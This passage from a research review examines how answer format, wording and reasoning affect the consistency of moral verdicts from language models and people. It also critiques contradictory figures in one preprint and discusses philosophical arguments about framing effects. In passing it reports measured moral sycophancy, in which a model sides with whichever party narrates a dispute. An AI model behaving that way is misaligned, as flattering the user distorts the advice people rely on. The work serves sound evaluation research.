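- GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was near a tie on seventeen of the eighteen dilemmas, so the format had every chance to move it. The estimated shift from the word was only −0.03. That is good evidence of resistance, although the interval, from −0.12 to +0.09, doesn't exclude a modest effect.
- Gemini 3 Flash was near a tie on only three dilemmas. On those, the fit suggests a strong preference for "no" and a weaker one for the first answer, which partly canceled out.
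- Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning had an $s$ of 0.03. Its answers jumped so abruptly that eighteen dilemmas couldn't determine how susceptible it was.

Temperature alone doesn't determine $s$. Huang ran every model at temperature 1, yet $s$ ranged from 0.03 to 0.95. In two open models whose token probabilities Huang could read directly, turning on reasoning roughly halved $s$ with the temperature setting unchanged.

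Huang also tested the curve on ten new dilemmas, fitting it to Haiku 4.5's answers on the original ones and recording predictions before decoding the new yes-or-no answers. The predicted average effects were −0.44 for word and −0.37 for position, and the observed averages were −0.49 and −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39 between predicted and observed effects, so the averages were close partly because errors canceled out. For position, assuming that the old average would stay the same worked better than the curve. The distinction between resistant and settled models is sound, but this test provides modest support for the particular formula.

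### Does reasoning help?

Before comparing reasoning settings, Huang checked how much the models reasoned. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning tokens in 99% of calls, and Luna produced none in about 60%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was allowed 8,000 tokens but used a median of seven. Madur's paraphrase tests had the same problem with Claude's thinking mode. A study that reports only the setting may therefore be comparing conditions in which the model did about the same amount of reasoning.

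When models did reason at length, the largest biases shrank, but reasoning didn't help with everything. Sonnet 4.5's difference moved toward zero by 0.70, Haiku 4.5's by 0.31 and Opus 5's by 0.28. At maximum effort, Sonnet 4.6's preference for the last answer nearly disappeared, going from −0.13 to −0.02, but its preference about words remained. Huang collected the maximum-effort answers about two weeks after the others, so changes in the service could have contributed. GPT-5.4-mini's yes-or-no difference rose from +0.01 to +0.19 at low effort, then fell to +0.11 at high effort.

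Checking only the yes-or-no difference can miss an improvement. Luna's yes-or-no difference stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at every setting, while its preference for the affirmative verdict with neutral labels fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22.

### Letting the model answer in its own words

The last method removes the answer code. The model reads the dilemma and states what it would do, with an instruction not to answer with yes, no or a letter. A second model, the judge, then classifies the reply as choosing to break the rule, choosing to keep it, or making no clear choice, without giving its own opinion of the dilemma.

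Two judges, one from the Claude family and one from the GPT family, classified 23,035 replies from 21 configurations. Both found a clear choice in 97.5% of them. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored, and disagreed only about whether a reply had made a choice. Reversing the order of the judge's own options didn't reverse any of 2,257 decisions, and using neutral labels didn't reverse any of 1,123.

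This is far better than the result in the Reddit study, where a model sorting free-form replies agreed with human raters only about half the time. Huang's task was easier because there were only two possible decisions and the prompt required the model to choose one. Huang also classified 120 difficult cases without seeing the judges' labels. Disagreements about which option a reply favored were very rare, but Huang agreed with one judge 88% of the time and with the other 78% on whether the reply had made a clear choice.

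The 99.3% shows only that the judges can read a decision reliably, not that a model makes the same decision each time someone asks. Comparing the methods gives better evidence of that. Across dilemmas, the free-text decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the ratings, and also with the stance $z$ from the counterbalanced yes-or-no questions. Three quite different methods thus ranked the dilemmas similarly, which would be unlikely if the models had no stable leanings and were only reacting to labels.

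### How far the results reach

Huang's roughly one million answers cover only eighteen dilemmas in the main analysis, and some comparisons used fewer because the decoding program couldn't read enough answers. Huang calculated the intervals by resampling whole dilemmas, but in a simulation the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 90% of the time. This casts doubt on the smallest effects but not the largest. After correction for the number of comparisons, 20 of the 23 configurations still showed a bias.

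The dilemmas are also published and familiar, so models may have seen them in training. Format may affect their answers more or less in cases they don't recognize. Huang, the study's only author, was the only human to check the judges' classifications. Another group could repeat much of the analysis, because Huang prepared a package with the prompts, the replies and the code to recompute the estimates.

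Huang never edited the stories, so the study can't show how much of the flip rates in earlier rewording experiments came from wording and how much from format. It does show that format can make structural consistency look higher or lower than it is. If Sonnet 4.5 judged surface pairs using only the question "Do you approve?", it might answer "no" nearly every time and earn a high score without responding to the scenarios, like Ben, the manager who almost always recommended layoffs.

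Researchers who test surface pairs should use the same format for both versions of a pair, so that a change of label can't cause a flip. They should also repeat each pair with the question reversed and with the options in the other order, and count verdicts by the action chosen, not by the letter or word the model answers with. If a model gives both versions of nearly every pair the same verdict within each format, but recommends a layoff in one format and opposes it in another, its verdict depends on the format.

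## Do people and language models score alike on the same pairs?

*The Context Sensitivity Paradox* reports structural consistency scores of 0.84 for people and 0.87 for language models in the same table. The two scores measure different things, so their closeness doesn't show that people and models are similarly consistent. Several other figures in the preprint contradict each other.

### The study and its scores

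Westover recruited 324 people through professional networks and partner organizations between September and November 2024, and analyzed the answers of 300. All worked at manager level or above, 61% were in the United States, and 67% had a graduate degree. Each read 20 of the 240 workplace scenarios, recommended a course of action and explained it in writing. They then judged four surface pairs, in which the two versions differed in wording, sentence order or number format.

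The models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of which now have successors. Each answered every scenario ten times at each of four temperatures, for 28,800 replies in total. Their structural consistency was 0.92 at temperature 0.3, 0.87 at both 0.5 and 0.7, and 0.82 at 1.0.

The main comparison uses temperature 0.7. Westover acknowledges choosing that setting after seeing that it made models vary about as much as people (0.41 for models, 0.42 for people) on a broader measure that also counted changes in ethical reasoning and priorities. Models varied much less than people at 0.3 and more at 1.0, so the similarity on that measure reflects the choice of temperature.

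### Two scores with one name

The human score counts matching pairs, while the model score is the modal share of ten versions, which is a more generous measure. The averages alone don't allow an exact conversion, but they do set limits. If every reply chose one of the two options, the scores compare as follows:

| | Reported score | Share of matching pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 0.84 |
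| Models at 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.84–0.91 |
| Models at 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Models at 0.7 | 0.87 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Models at 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.68–0.80 |

Whether the models or people are more consistent depends on the models' temperature, which the researcher chooses. At 0.3, the models would be at least as consistent as people. At 0.7, they could be anywhere between nine points less consistent and two points more consistent, and at 1.0 they would be less consistent.

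Even this conversion is valid only if the models judged ten different wordings of each scenario. Westover describes that procedure, then gives another, labeled "what we likely did", in which only some of the ten runs used reworded text. In that case, the 0.87 partly measures how often a model gives the same answer to the same text. The 28,800 replies allow only ten per scenario at each temperature, so if all ten used reworded text, there were no repeats of unchanged text to provide a noise floor.

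People also judged four pairs, from scenarios the preprint doesn't identify, while the models' score covers all 240 scenarios. Memory may also have raised the human score.

### Figures that cannot all be right

Four pairs allow only five scores, in steps of 0.25, which limits how tightly a group's scores can cluster around their average. For an average $m$ between 0.75 and 1, the standard deviation is smallest when everyone scores either 0.75 or 1, and it then equals

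$$\sqrt{(1-m)(m-0.75)}$$

In one passage, Westover gives an average of 0.845 and a standard deviation of 0.093. With that average, the standard deviation must be at least 0.121, so at least one of the two reported figures is wrong.

Another passage gives an average of 0.84 and a standard deviation of 0.12. Those figures are possible only if almost nobody matched on fewer than three pairs. If each pair had the same 84% chance of a match, about 12% of people would have matched on two or fewer. The preprint also reports that only the top 15% of people scored above 0.90. On this scale, they must have scored 1 and everyone else 0.75 or less, so the average could be at most 0.79.

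Other details conflict too:

- Each participant supposedly saw only one version of each base case, but judged 20 scenarios drawn from fifteen base cases.
- The typical word count is 287, and the average time per scenario is 58.8 seconds. If 287 words is the length of one answer, people wrote almost five words a second, including reading time. If it is the total for 20 answers, the average answer had about 14 words, well below the 25-word threshold for review.
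- The version of GPT-4 is dated January 2025, but Westover reports using it in September 2024.
- Two tables sort the same 720 model results into four groups. One puts 158 of them in the group most responsive to context and the other puts 47 there, yet both tables come with the same test statistic, 87.6.

Any one of these could be a slip in writing up, but together they make it unsafe to rely on a difference of 0.03 between people and models. Other researchers can't easily settle the matter, because the posted preprint is missing the appendix that was supposed to contain the full set of scenarios. It also has no data access statement and doesn't list what is in the supplementary files it mentions.

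Westover discusses other limits at length, including the mostly Western sample, the hypothetical decisions and the choice of temperature, but none of these explains the contradictions in the numbers.

### Why the three-part breakdown fails

Westover also tries to divide all variation in moral judgment into three parts. One is structural inconsistency, which is one minus structural consistency $S$. Another is "contextual responsiveness", $C$, the extra share of the variance in verdicts that contested features explain, such as whether the scenario names a worker. Westover calls the remainder "arbitrary variation", $V$, and requires the three to add up to 1:

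$$(1-S) + C + V = 1, \quad \text{so} \quad V = S - C$$

$S$ is a share of reworded pairs and $C$ is a share of the variance in verdicts across scenarios, so subtracting one from the other gives a number with no clear meaning.

The formula can count consistent judgments as arbitrary. Suppose a manager decides every dilemma by asking which option is more honest. Her verdicts differ from case to case, but neither the wording nor a worker's name affects them. She has $S = 1$ and $C = 0$, so $V = 1$ and all her variation counts as arbitrary. A second manager has $S = 0.6$ and $C = 0.3$, which makes her arbitrary variation 0.3. If she becomes more consistent and $S$ rises to 0.9 while $C$ stays the same, her arbitrary variation doubles to 0.6.

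For someone who gives the same verdict in every scenario, the formula would give $V = 1$, but Westover uses a special rule that sets $V$ to 0, so the three parts add up to 0.

The reported values don't follow the formula consistently either. The methods section reports an average arbitrary variation of 0.329 for people, but its averages for $S$ and $C$ (0.845 and 0.274) imply 0.571. The results section uses a different estimate of $C$, 0.224, and reports 0.621. There, Westover withdraws an earlier claim that most variation is systematic and concludes that nearly two-thirds is arbitrary. The abstract and the discussion still put the arbitrary share at about one-third, and the discussion repeats the withdrawn claim.

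For models, the preprint calculates variation as $V = 1 - S - C$ and describes this as the same calculation it uses for people. The models' averages of 0.870 for $S$ and 0.237 for $C$ give −0.107, a negative amount of variation.

Westover uses the breakdown to recommend bounded particularism, the view that moderate sensitivity to context is best because people who have it show the least arbitrary variation. But under the formula, responding more to contested features lowers arbitrary variation whenever structural consistency stays the same. The recommended targets for organizations also can't all be met at once. If $S$ is above 0.85 and $C$ is at most 0.30, $V$ must be above 0.55, but its target is below 0.30.

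A related analysis attributes 69% of the difference in contextual responsiveness between people and models to people's greater attention to relationships. But its listed sample has 133 people and no models, so the analysis can't explain a difference between people and models.

### What remains of the preprint

The definition of structural consistency and the idea of testing surface changes separately from contested ones don't depend on these figures. The fall in models' scores as temperature rises is plausible, but the exact values need checking. The human score is close to what Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found, but they used different dilemmas, so their result doesn't confirm it.

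In one example, the share of respondents who protected jobs rose from 42% to 67% when the scenario named Maria Rodriguez and mentioned her three children and long service. This 25-point shift is large enough to be worth another test that separates the name from the extra facts. The preprint doesn't show whether people or models are more consistent when only wording, order or number format changes.

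### A preference for "no" in models but not in people

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) provides better evidence on a related question. It compares how people and models respond when the dilemma stays the same but the yes-or-no question that follows it changes.

Their first study gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to several language models. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good. In others, breaking a moral rule would produce a better outcome. Huang traces the dilemmas reused in the later yes-or-no experiments to a collection based on historical events. The models either advised someone facing the dilemma or answered as a research participant would. An earlier preprint of the work, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists the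 models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, with GPT-4o as a further comparison.

Models were more altruistic than people when self-interest was at stake. In the dilemmas about moral rules, both favored inaction, but the models did so more strongly.

Declining to act usually means answering "no", so that result could reflect a bias toward inaction or toward the word "no". To tell these apart, Cheung and colleagues reworded the questions in a second study, with 474 people, so that the same course of action required a "yes" in one version and a "no" in the other. A model that answers "no" to both versions gives contradictory advice.

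Most of the models tended to answer "no", so their decision or advice could reverse when the question was reversed. People showed no such tendency. The models' preference for inaction also remained, so the bias toward "no" doesn't fully explain it. In the earlier preprint, GPT-4o did not show the bias toward "no".

A third study, with 491 people, found the same biases in models on everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. Cheung and colleagues also compared models with and without the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, and concluded that this training was the likely source of the biases. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the patterns appeared with different ways of prompting the models.

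This difference between people and the models of that period concerns the answer format rather than structural consistency. The result also measures only a net lean in one direction, so people's verdicts could have flipped both ways, with the flips canceling out. It doesn't carry over to every later model, since Huang found that the size and direction of such biases vary between models.

### Studies that gave both groups the same texts

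Few published studies, if any, give people and models the same pairs, differing only in wording, order or number format, and score both groups the same way. Two studies come close, but their pairs also differ in other ways.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) includes a survey of people on moral scenarios also given to models. People chose the rule-breaking action about 57% of the time in the original scenarios. The researchers then added details about relationships, emotions or consequences, and each type of detail made people more likely to choose that action. Relationships had the largest effect, about 12 percentage points. The moral relevance of such details is contested, which makes them different from surface features such as wording or order.

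*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) made small edits to 30 short moral scenarios that changed their meaning, whereas the edits in a surface pair preserve it. In one scenario, a man cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him" in the original and "to shave him" in the revision, a difference of one letter. People and GPT-4o-mini both rated the morality of each version.

In another item, a person always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. People gave this an average rating of 2.56. When the item was changed so that the person pays off debts before buying food for their children, the average fell to −0.32. GPT-4o-mini's rating barely changed, from 3.70 to 3.81. A model that doesn't respond to such a change would also not respond to the difference between "50" and "fifty", and it could outscore people on surface pairs because it is less sensitive to the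 facts.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

People and models would need to judge the same pairs, because some scenarios are harder to decide than others. In the survey from *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, the tendency to choose the rule-breaking action varied more than twice as much between scenarios as between people (standard deviations of 1.25 and 0.55 on the statistical model's scale). If people judge the hard scenarios and models judge the easy ones, the models will look more consistent just because their scenarios were easier. The set should also include some pairs in which the facts change, to identify respondents who score high by ignoring the facts.

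The answer format has to be the same too, with the meaning of "yes" and "no" reversed in half of the trials. Both groups should also be scored the same way, most simply by the share of pairs that get the same judgment. Each comparison should be between two answers from the same person or model, because pooling three models as one respondent would mix inconsistency within a model with disagreement between models.

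Both also need unchanged repeats. Here are invented flip rates that would produce the preprint's headline scores of 0.84 and 0.87:

| | Flips when reworded | Flips when unchanged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16% | 14% | 2 points |
| Model | 13% | 1% | 12 points |

The model has higher structural consistency than people, but wording affects it far more. The people in this example are mostly undecided, so they would change many of their answers even if the wording stayed the same. Without the middle column, a reader would wrongly conclude that people are more sensitive to wording.

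When testing people, researchers should hide the repeats among other cases and leave the same delay between the two items in reworded and unchanged pairs. When testing models, they should report the temperature and choose it before seeing the human results. Ideally, they should test several temperatures, including the one used in practice, because no setting corresponds to a human being.

The comparison also needs about 2,200 independent pairs of answers from each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a score of 0.84 from one of 0.87. The 300 people in *The Context Sensitivity Paradox* supplied 1,200 pairs, not all of them independent.

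## What does a high or low score show about moral judgment?

A high score shows that changes in wording didn't change the verdicts, but it doesn't show that the verdicts depend on the facts. Someone who answers "no" to every moral question has a structural consistency of 1, because her verdict on a case with "50 employees" always matches her verdict on the same case with "fifty staff members".

### Adding pairs in which the verdict should change

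Researchers can detect this with contrast pairs, two versions of a scenario that differ in a fact that ought to change the verdict. Suppose a manager can dismiss ten workers. In one version, this is the only way to save the company's other 190 jobs. In the other, the company is profitable and the savings would pay for her bonus. Few moral views that allow the dismissals in the first version also allow them in the second.

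Here are four imaginary respondents who each judge 40 surface pairs and 40 contrast pairs (the coin tosser's figures are averages):

| Respondent | Surface pairs that match | Contrast pairs that change as expected | Contrast pairs that change the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Judges by the facts | 36 | 34 | 0 |
| Has it backwards | 40 | 0 | 40 |

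The respondent who judges by the facts scores lower on structural consistency than two of the others, but she is the only one who does well on both tests. The last column is needed because the fourth respondent changes her verdict on every contrast pair, approving the dismissals only when they pay for the bonus.

Subtracting the third column of numbers from the second gives a score for sensitivity to the facts. If a respondent answers "yes" with probability $q$ whatever the text says, she changes from "yes" to "no" with probability $q(1-q)$ and from "no" to "yes" with the same probability. The two cancel, so anyone who ignores the text scores 0 on average, however often she answers "yes".

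Contrast pairs are harder to score than surface pairs because the researcher has to decide which verdicts are right. If she uses only cases on which nearly everyone agrees, wording will have little effect on them, so she also needs close cases among her surface pairs. The factual change in a contrast pair must be large enough to justify a different verdict, since someone who opposes dismissing 50 people has no reason to change her mind about 60. A respondent could also pass by reacting to the word "bonus" alone. Mentioning a bonus in both versions, and having the manager turn it down in the first, would prevent this.

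### Right answers for the right reasons

Haas, the philosopher Joshua May and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities recommend a similar combination of tests in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of May's university, they distinguish giving appropriate answers (moral performance) from giving them because of morally relevant considerations (moral competence). For example, protecting a surprise party makes lying to a spouse more acceptable, while the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues want researchers to vary both morally relevant and irrelevant details within each question, and to repeat the questions in different wordings and formats.

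They also want new questions, because models were trained on the published ones and on commentary about the answers. This could explain why some models refused an insider trade in every wording. May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be.

Identifying the morally relevant features of a scenario is a separate skill from giving a verdict. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues found in *Discerning What Matters* that several models were worse than people at identifying these features when scenarios also included irrelevant details.

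*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* tested how 22 models respond to features known to shift people's judgments. It used 302 of Scherrer and colleagues' ambiguous scenarios, in which one option breaks a moral rule. GPT-4o wrote up to three new versions of each. One spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, so that "hostages" became "your family".

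Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, they responded most to the benefits, while people responded most to relationships. Models that followed rules more strictly in the original scenarios shifted about as much as the others.

These shifts don't work as a contrast score, because people disagree about whether features such as relationships should affect moral judgment. Some of the added benefits are also closer to surface changes, because a phrase such as "to prevent greater loss of life" may only repeat what a reader had already worked out.

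The study also found that a model can agree with people about the original scenarios without shifting its judgments as they do. GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 65% of twenty scenarios, and OpenHermes, a small older model, agreed on 35%. Yet OpenHermes's shifts followed people's more closely when the new version stressed benefits (a correlation of 0.52, against 0.40 for GPT-4o mini) or suffering (0.61 against 0.50). However, with only twenty scenarios, chance can easily produce a rank correlation of up to about 0.45, and just three of the eighteen correlations in the main comparison are higher than that.

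### Training that improved consistency and little else

If consistency were a good sign of sound judgment, training that raised one might be expected to raise the other. An experiment from October 2026 suggests otherwise. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue well about moral dilemmas. The model supplied its own rewards:

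1. A larger model extracted dilemmas from four classic novels. A logic program kept the 156 in which, as encoded, nobody could fulfill both of two duties.
2. For each dilemma, the small model wrote eight arguments from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism.
3. The same model compared every pair of arguments twice, once in each order, which took 56 comparisons. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
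4. Training made the winning kinds of argument more likely.

The researchers then tested the model on material it hadn't trained on:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that flip when the options trade places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepting the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Choosing the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

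Flips fell by more than half, moral sycophancy barely changed, and accuracy on the fables dropped by about three points. The model also used "must" and "should" more often and hedged less.

Moral sycophancy here means siding with the narrator, whichever party to a dispute is telling the story. This is a kind of inconsistency, because the model judges both people to be in the right. The experiment therefore partly shows that a model can become more consistent in one way without becoming more consistent in another. The training also didn't reduce order effects everywhere. When the model compared arguments written by people, reversing the order of the arguments changed its preference in 29.9% of pairs before training and 38.5% afterward.

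The evidence that judgment got worse is weaker than the evidence that it failed to improve. Matching a fable to its moral partly tests reading. The model scored its own responses for how often it accepted a user's framing, though the rate also rose when a larger model from the same family did the scoring. The flip rates include randomness from sampling at temperature 0.7, so the model may have become more decisive without becoming less sensitive to order. The researchers trained only one size of model and ran each version of the training once.

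Their advice to measure consistency and validity separately is sound but hard to follow where people don't agree on the right answers. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar review 69 papers and favor assessing whether a model's answers are reasonable and consistent over scoring them against a supposed ground truth. Contrast pairs fall between these positions because they require agreement only on a few clear cases.

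### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument from low scores

Philosophers have mostly been interested in what inconsistency shows. Many of them treat intuitions, the judgments people make about a case without working them out from other beliefs, as evidence for or against moral theories. In 2008, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that framing effects undermine this practice. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

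1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know it, those intuitions need support from other beliefs.
2. Intuitions that are subject to framing effects are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know this.
5. So in those circumstances, moral intuitions need support from other beliefs.

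He argues against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without any such support. According to Hermann (2017), the conclusion of this argument applies to every moral belief, including those that no one has tested for framing effects.

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first premise but objects that the second ignores the size of the effect. Few philosophers think a belief needs a perfectly reliable source to be justified, since that standard would make most beliefs based on sight unjustified too. Justification depends on how likely it is that a different frame would have produced the opposite judgment. Sinnott-Armstrong says a 45% chance of error would clearly be too high, but he never estimates the actual chance.

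### How many verdicts does framing change?

Demaree-Cotton uses published experiments to estimate how many people would keep the same moral judgment if a case were presented differently. In one experiment, a man lies to sell a defective car, and the buyer is either a stranger or a friend. When the stranger version came first, 88% of participants judged it worse to deceive the friend. When the friend version came first, 66% did. From this 22-point difference, she concludes that 22% of people would have changed their judgment if the order had been different and 78% would not. Across thirty such results, an average of 80% would not have changed. She considers that high enough for an intuition to count as justified until someone gives a reason to doubt it.

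Her method understates how many judgments change, because a difference between two groups gives only the smallest possible flip rate. For the car, the true rate could be from 22% to 46%. Averaged over all thirty results, the range is 20% to about 69%. The upper end is implausible, but the percentages alone can't rule it out. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong make this objection to all the earlier work in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, and they gave the same people both versions instead.

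Counting only the thirty results with a statistically significant difference pushes her estimate in the other direction. Including the twelve nonsignificant results in her table lowers the average difference from 20 points to about 16.

Most of the results come from changing the order in which people judged several cases. The rest come from changing whether the person in the story is "you" or someone else, and Demaree-Cotton doubts that this difference is morally irrelevant. None of the results come from plain rewording.

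### From flips to errors

Demaree-Cotton describes intuitions that stay the same 80% of the time when the framing changes as about 80% reliable. Andow (2016) points out in *Reliable but not home free?* that this confuses reliability with consistency, since people can be consistently wrong.

The connection between the two is easy to work out. Suppose a moral question has one right answer and the two versions describe the same facts. When the verdict flips, exactly one of the two answers is wrong. When it doesn't, both are right or both are wrong. With a flip rate of $f$, the share of wrong answers must therefore satisfy

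$$\frac{f}{2} \;\le\; \text{error rate} \;\le\; 1-\frac{f}{2}$$

A flip rate of 20% means that between 10% and 90% of the answers are wrong. Framing effects alone could establish Sinnott-Armstrong's 45% error rate only if 90% of verdicts flipped. Even if every verdict flipped, that would establish only that half were wrong, so, as Andow observes, framing effects can never show that intuitions are wrong more often than right. A sceptic who wants to establish an error rate above half the flip rate needs other evidence.

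Andow nevertheless thinks that framing is a problem for moral philosophy, because it can change the strength of an intuition even when the verdict stays the same. Suppose two people both believe that it is wrong to claim benefits without a legal right to them, and that the state should support people with certain disabilities. If they differ in which belief they feel more strongly, they will probably design different benefit systems. In one of the studies that Andow cites, changing the order of the cases moved the average rating for opening a trapdoor under someone from 3.24 to 2.12 on a six-point scale. Both averages are below the midpoint, but 3.24 is close to it. The study had only 25 participants in each order, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

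He suggests that philosophers could rely on the direction of their intuitions and ignore the strength, but he doubts they would manage it, because people often weigh intuitions without noticing. Ignoring strength would also discard a lot of information. When two intuitions conflict, their relative strength is often the only guide to which one to follow.

Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, reject the argument that order effects show moral intuitions to be unreliable. They argue that when people answer after each case, those who have seen different cases have different information, and letting new information affect a judgment isn't a sign of unreliability. An order effect would be more troubling if people answered only after seeing all the cases, but Horne and Livengood consider the evidence for such effects weak. They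 add that order affects careful reasoning, testimony, memory and perception in the same sense, so a principle that discredits moral intuitions for this reason would discredit those as well. This counts against a rule that any order effect makes a judgment unreliable, but not against a rule based on the size of the effect, because order may affect memory less or more than it affects moral judgment.

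### From "some verdicts flip" to "this verdict is unreliable"

An average flip rate is a poor guide to a particular verdict if flips are concentrated in certain cases. In the kidney studies, people departed from their usual choice about 1% of the time in easy cases and up to 20% of the time in hard ones. Suppose that rewording also flips 1% of easy judgments and 20% of hard ones. Among 70 easy judgments and 30 hard ones, we would expect 0.7 and 6 flips respectively, for an overall rate of 6.7%. That is about seven times the rate for easy judgments and a third of the rate for hard ones.

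Demaree-Cotton also points out that most of the experiments use strange dilemmas where the right answer is hard to see, and that outside ethics, framing has less effect on strongly held attitudes. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau insists that no change of wording would alter his belief that it is wrong to torture a child. He is very likely right, and experiments about trolleys give him no reason to doubt it.

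Some of the evidence that verdicts flip mostly in close cases is circular, because researchers identified the close cases by how much the verdicts varied. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues avoid this problem by using human ratings to measure how close each comparison was in a test of argument quality. When they reversed the order of two arguments, the larger Gemma model changed its preference in 16.6% of the pairs that people rated about equal, but in only 2.6% of those with a clear winner. For the smaller model, the rates were 35.1% and 22.7%. Close cases therefore explain most of the larger model's flips but not the smaller one's. These results concern arguments, and moral verdicts may behave differently.

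Wording may also affect the clear cases even if verdicts change mostly in the close ones. Andow notes that if a frame shifted every intuition by the same amount, weak intuitions would cross the midpoint more often because they start closer to it. The effect in clear cases would then appear in ratings but not in yes-or-no verdicts.

Sinnott-Armstrong allows that a person can exempt a particular intuition if she has a special reason to think it belongs to a safer class. But he could reply that if she now believes torture is wrong partly because she knows that judgments about clear cases rarely flip, her belief seems to depend on an inference after all. Demaree-Cotton answers that two beliefs are involved. Knowing that framing effects are weak supports her belief that her intuition is justified. It also removes a reason to doubt that torture is wrong, but it doesn't give her a reason to believe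 it, and she holds that belief just as she did before.

The argument is stronger against intuitions about hard cases, which philosophers most often use to choose between theories. Someone who bases a theory on her verdict about a trolley case can't defend that verdict by pointing out that easy judgments are stable. She can test it by presenting the case to other people in several wordings. If the verdict stays the same across wordings, she still has to show that it is correct.

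### Three explanations of a flip

Suppose that a manager recommends dismissing the "50 employees" but keeping the "fifty staff members". She may have no settled view of the layoff. She may have one that her recorded answer failed to capture, because she misread the question, pressed the wrong key or favored whichever option came last. Or the two texts may have told her different things, for example if "staff" made her think of office workers. Only the first explanation reveals something about her moral judgment, and what it reveals is indecision. These explanations lead to different predictions:

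| Explanation | Same text again | Answer requested another way | Questions about the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No settled view | Verdict often changes | Verdict often changes | Same answers for both versions |
| Settled view, badly elicited | Errors recur if the format causes them | Both versions get the same verdict | Same answers for both versions |
| Texts convey different things | Each version keeps its verdict | The difference remains | Different answers |

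The first test is hardest to run with people, because they remember their earlier answers. Confidence ratings and response times can partly make up for this, since undecided people tend to be slower and less sure. Researchers can also show a person both of her answers at the end and ask about the difference. If one answer was a slip, she will usually know which one she meant. If she read the texts differently, she may be able to point to the word responsible. If she was undecided, she may be content with either answer. But people are good at inventing explanations, so these replies deserve less weight than answers to factual questions asked before people know that their verdicts conflict.

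With a language model, a researcher can run all three tests hundreds of times. Suppose that a model recommends dismissal in 90% of runs for "50 employees" and 30% for "fifty staff members". The verdicts for the two wordings differ in 66% of pairs, compared with a noise floor of 30%, so indecision explains less than half of the flips. The researcher then reverses the options, replaces the letters with other labels and asks for a free-text decision. The cases need to be close calls, because a bias may not change a settled verdict. If the gap disappears, the original format was producing it. If the gap remains, she asks the model how many people will lose their jobs, what work they do and who decided. Different answers would suggest that the two wordings conveyed different things.

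A respondent can pass all these tests, answering each wording steadily in every format and describing the facts identically, and still give a verdict that depends on the wording. Some of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents seem to have been in this position, because they saw that their answers to the disease problem conflicted and still wanted to give both. Such a person has a firm opinion about each description but no single opinion about the situation that both describe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may be a similar case, since it almost always chose to act under one paraphrase of a dilemma and almost never under another. But the published results don't include its answers to factual questions about the two texts, so it may have understood them differently.
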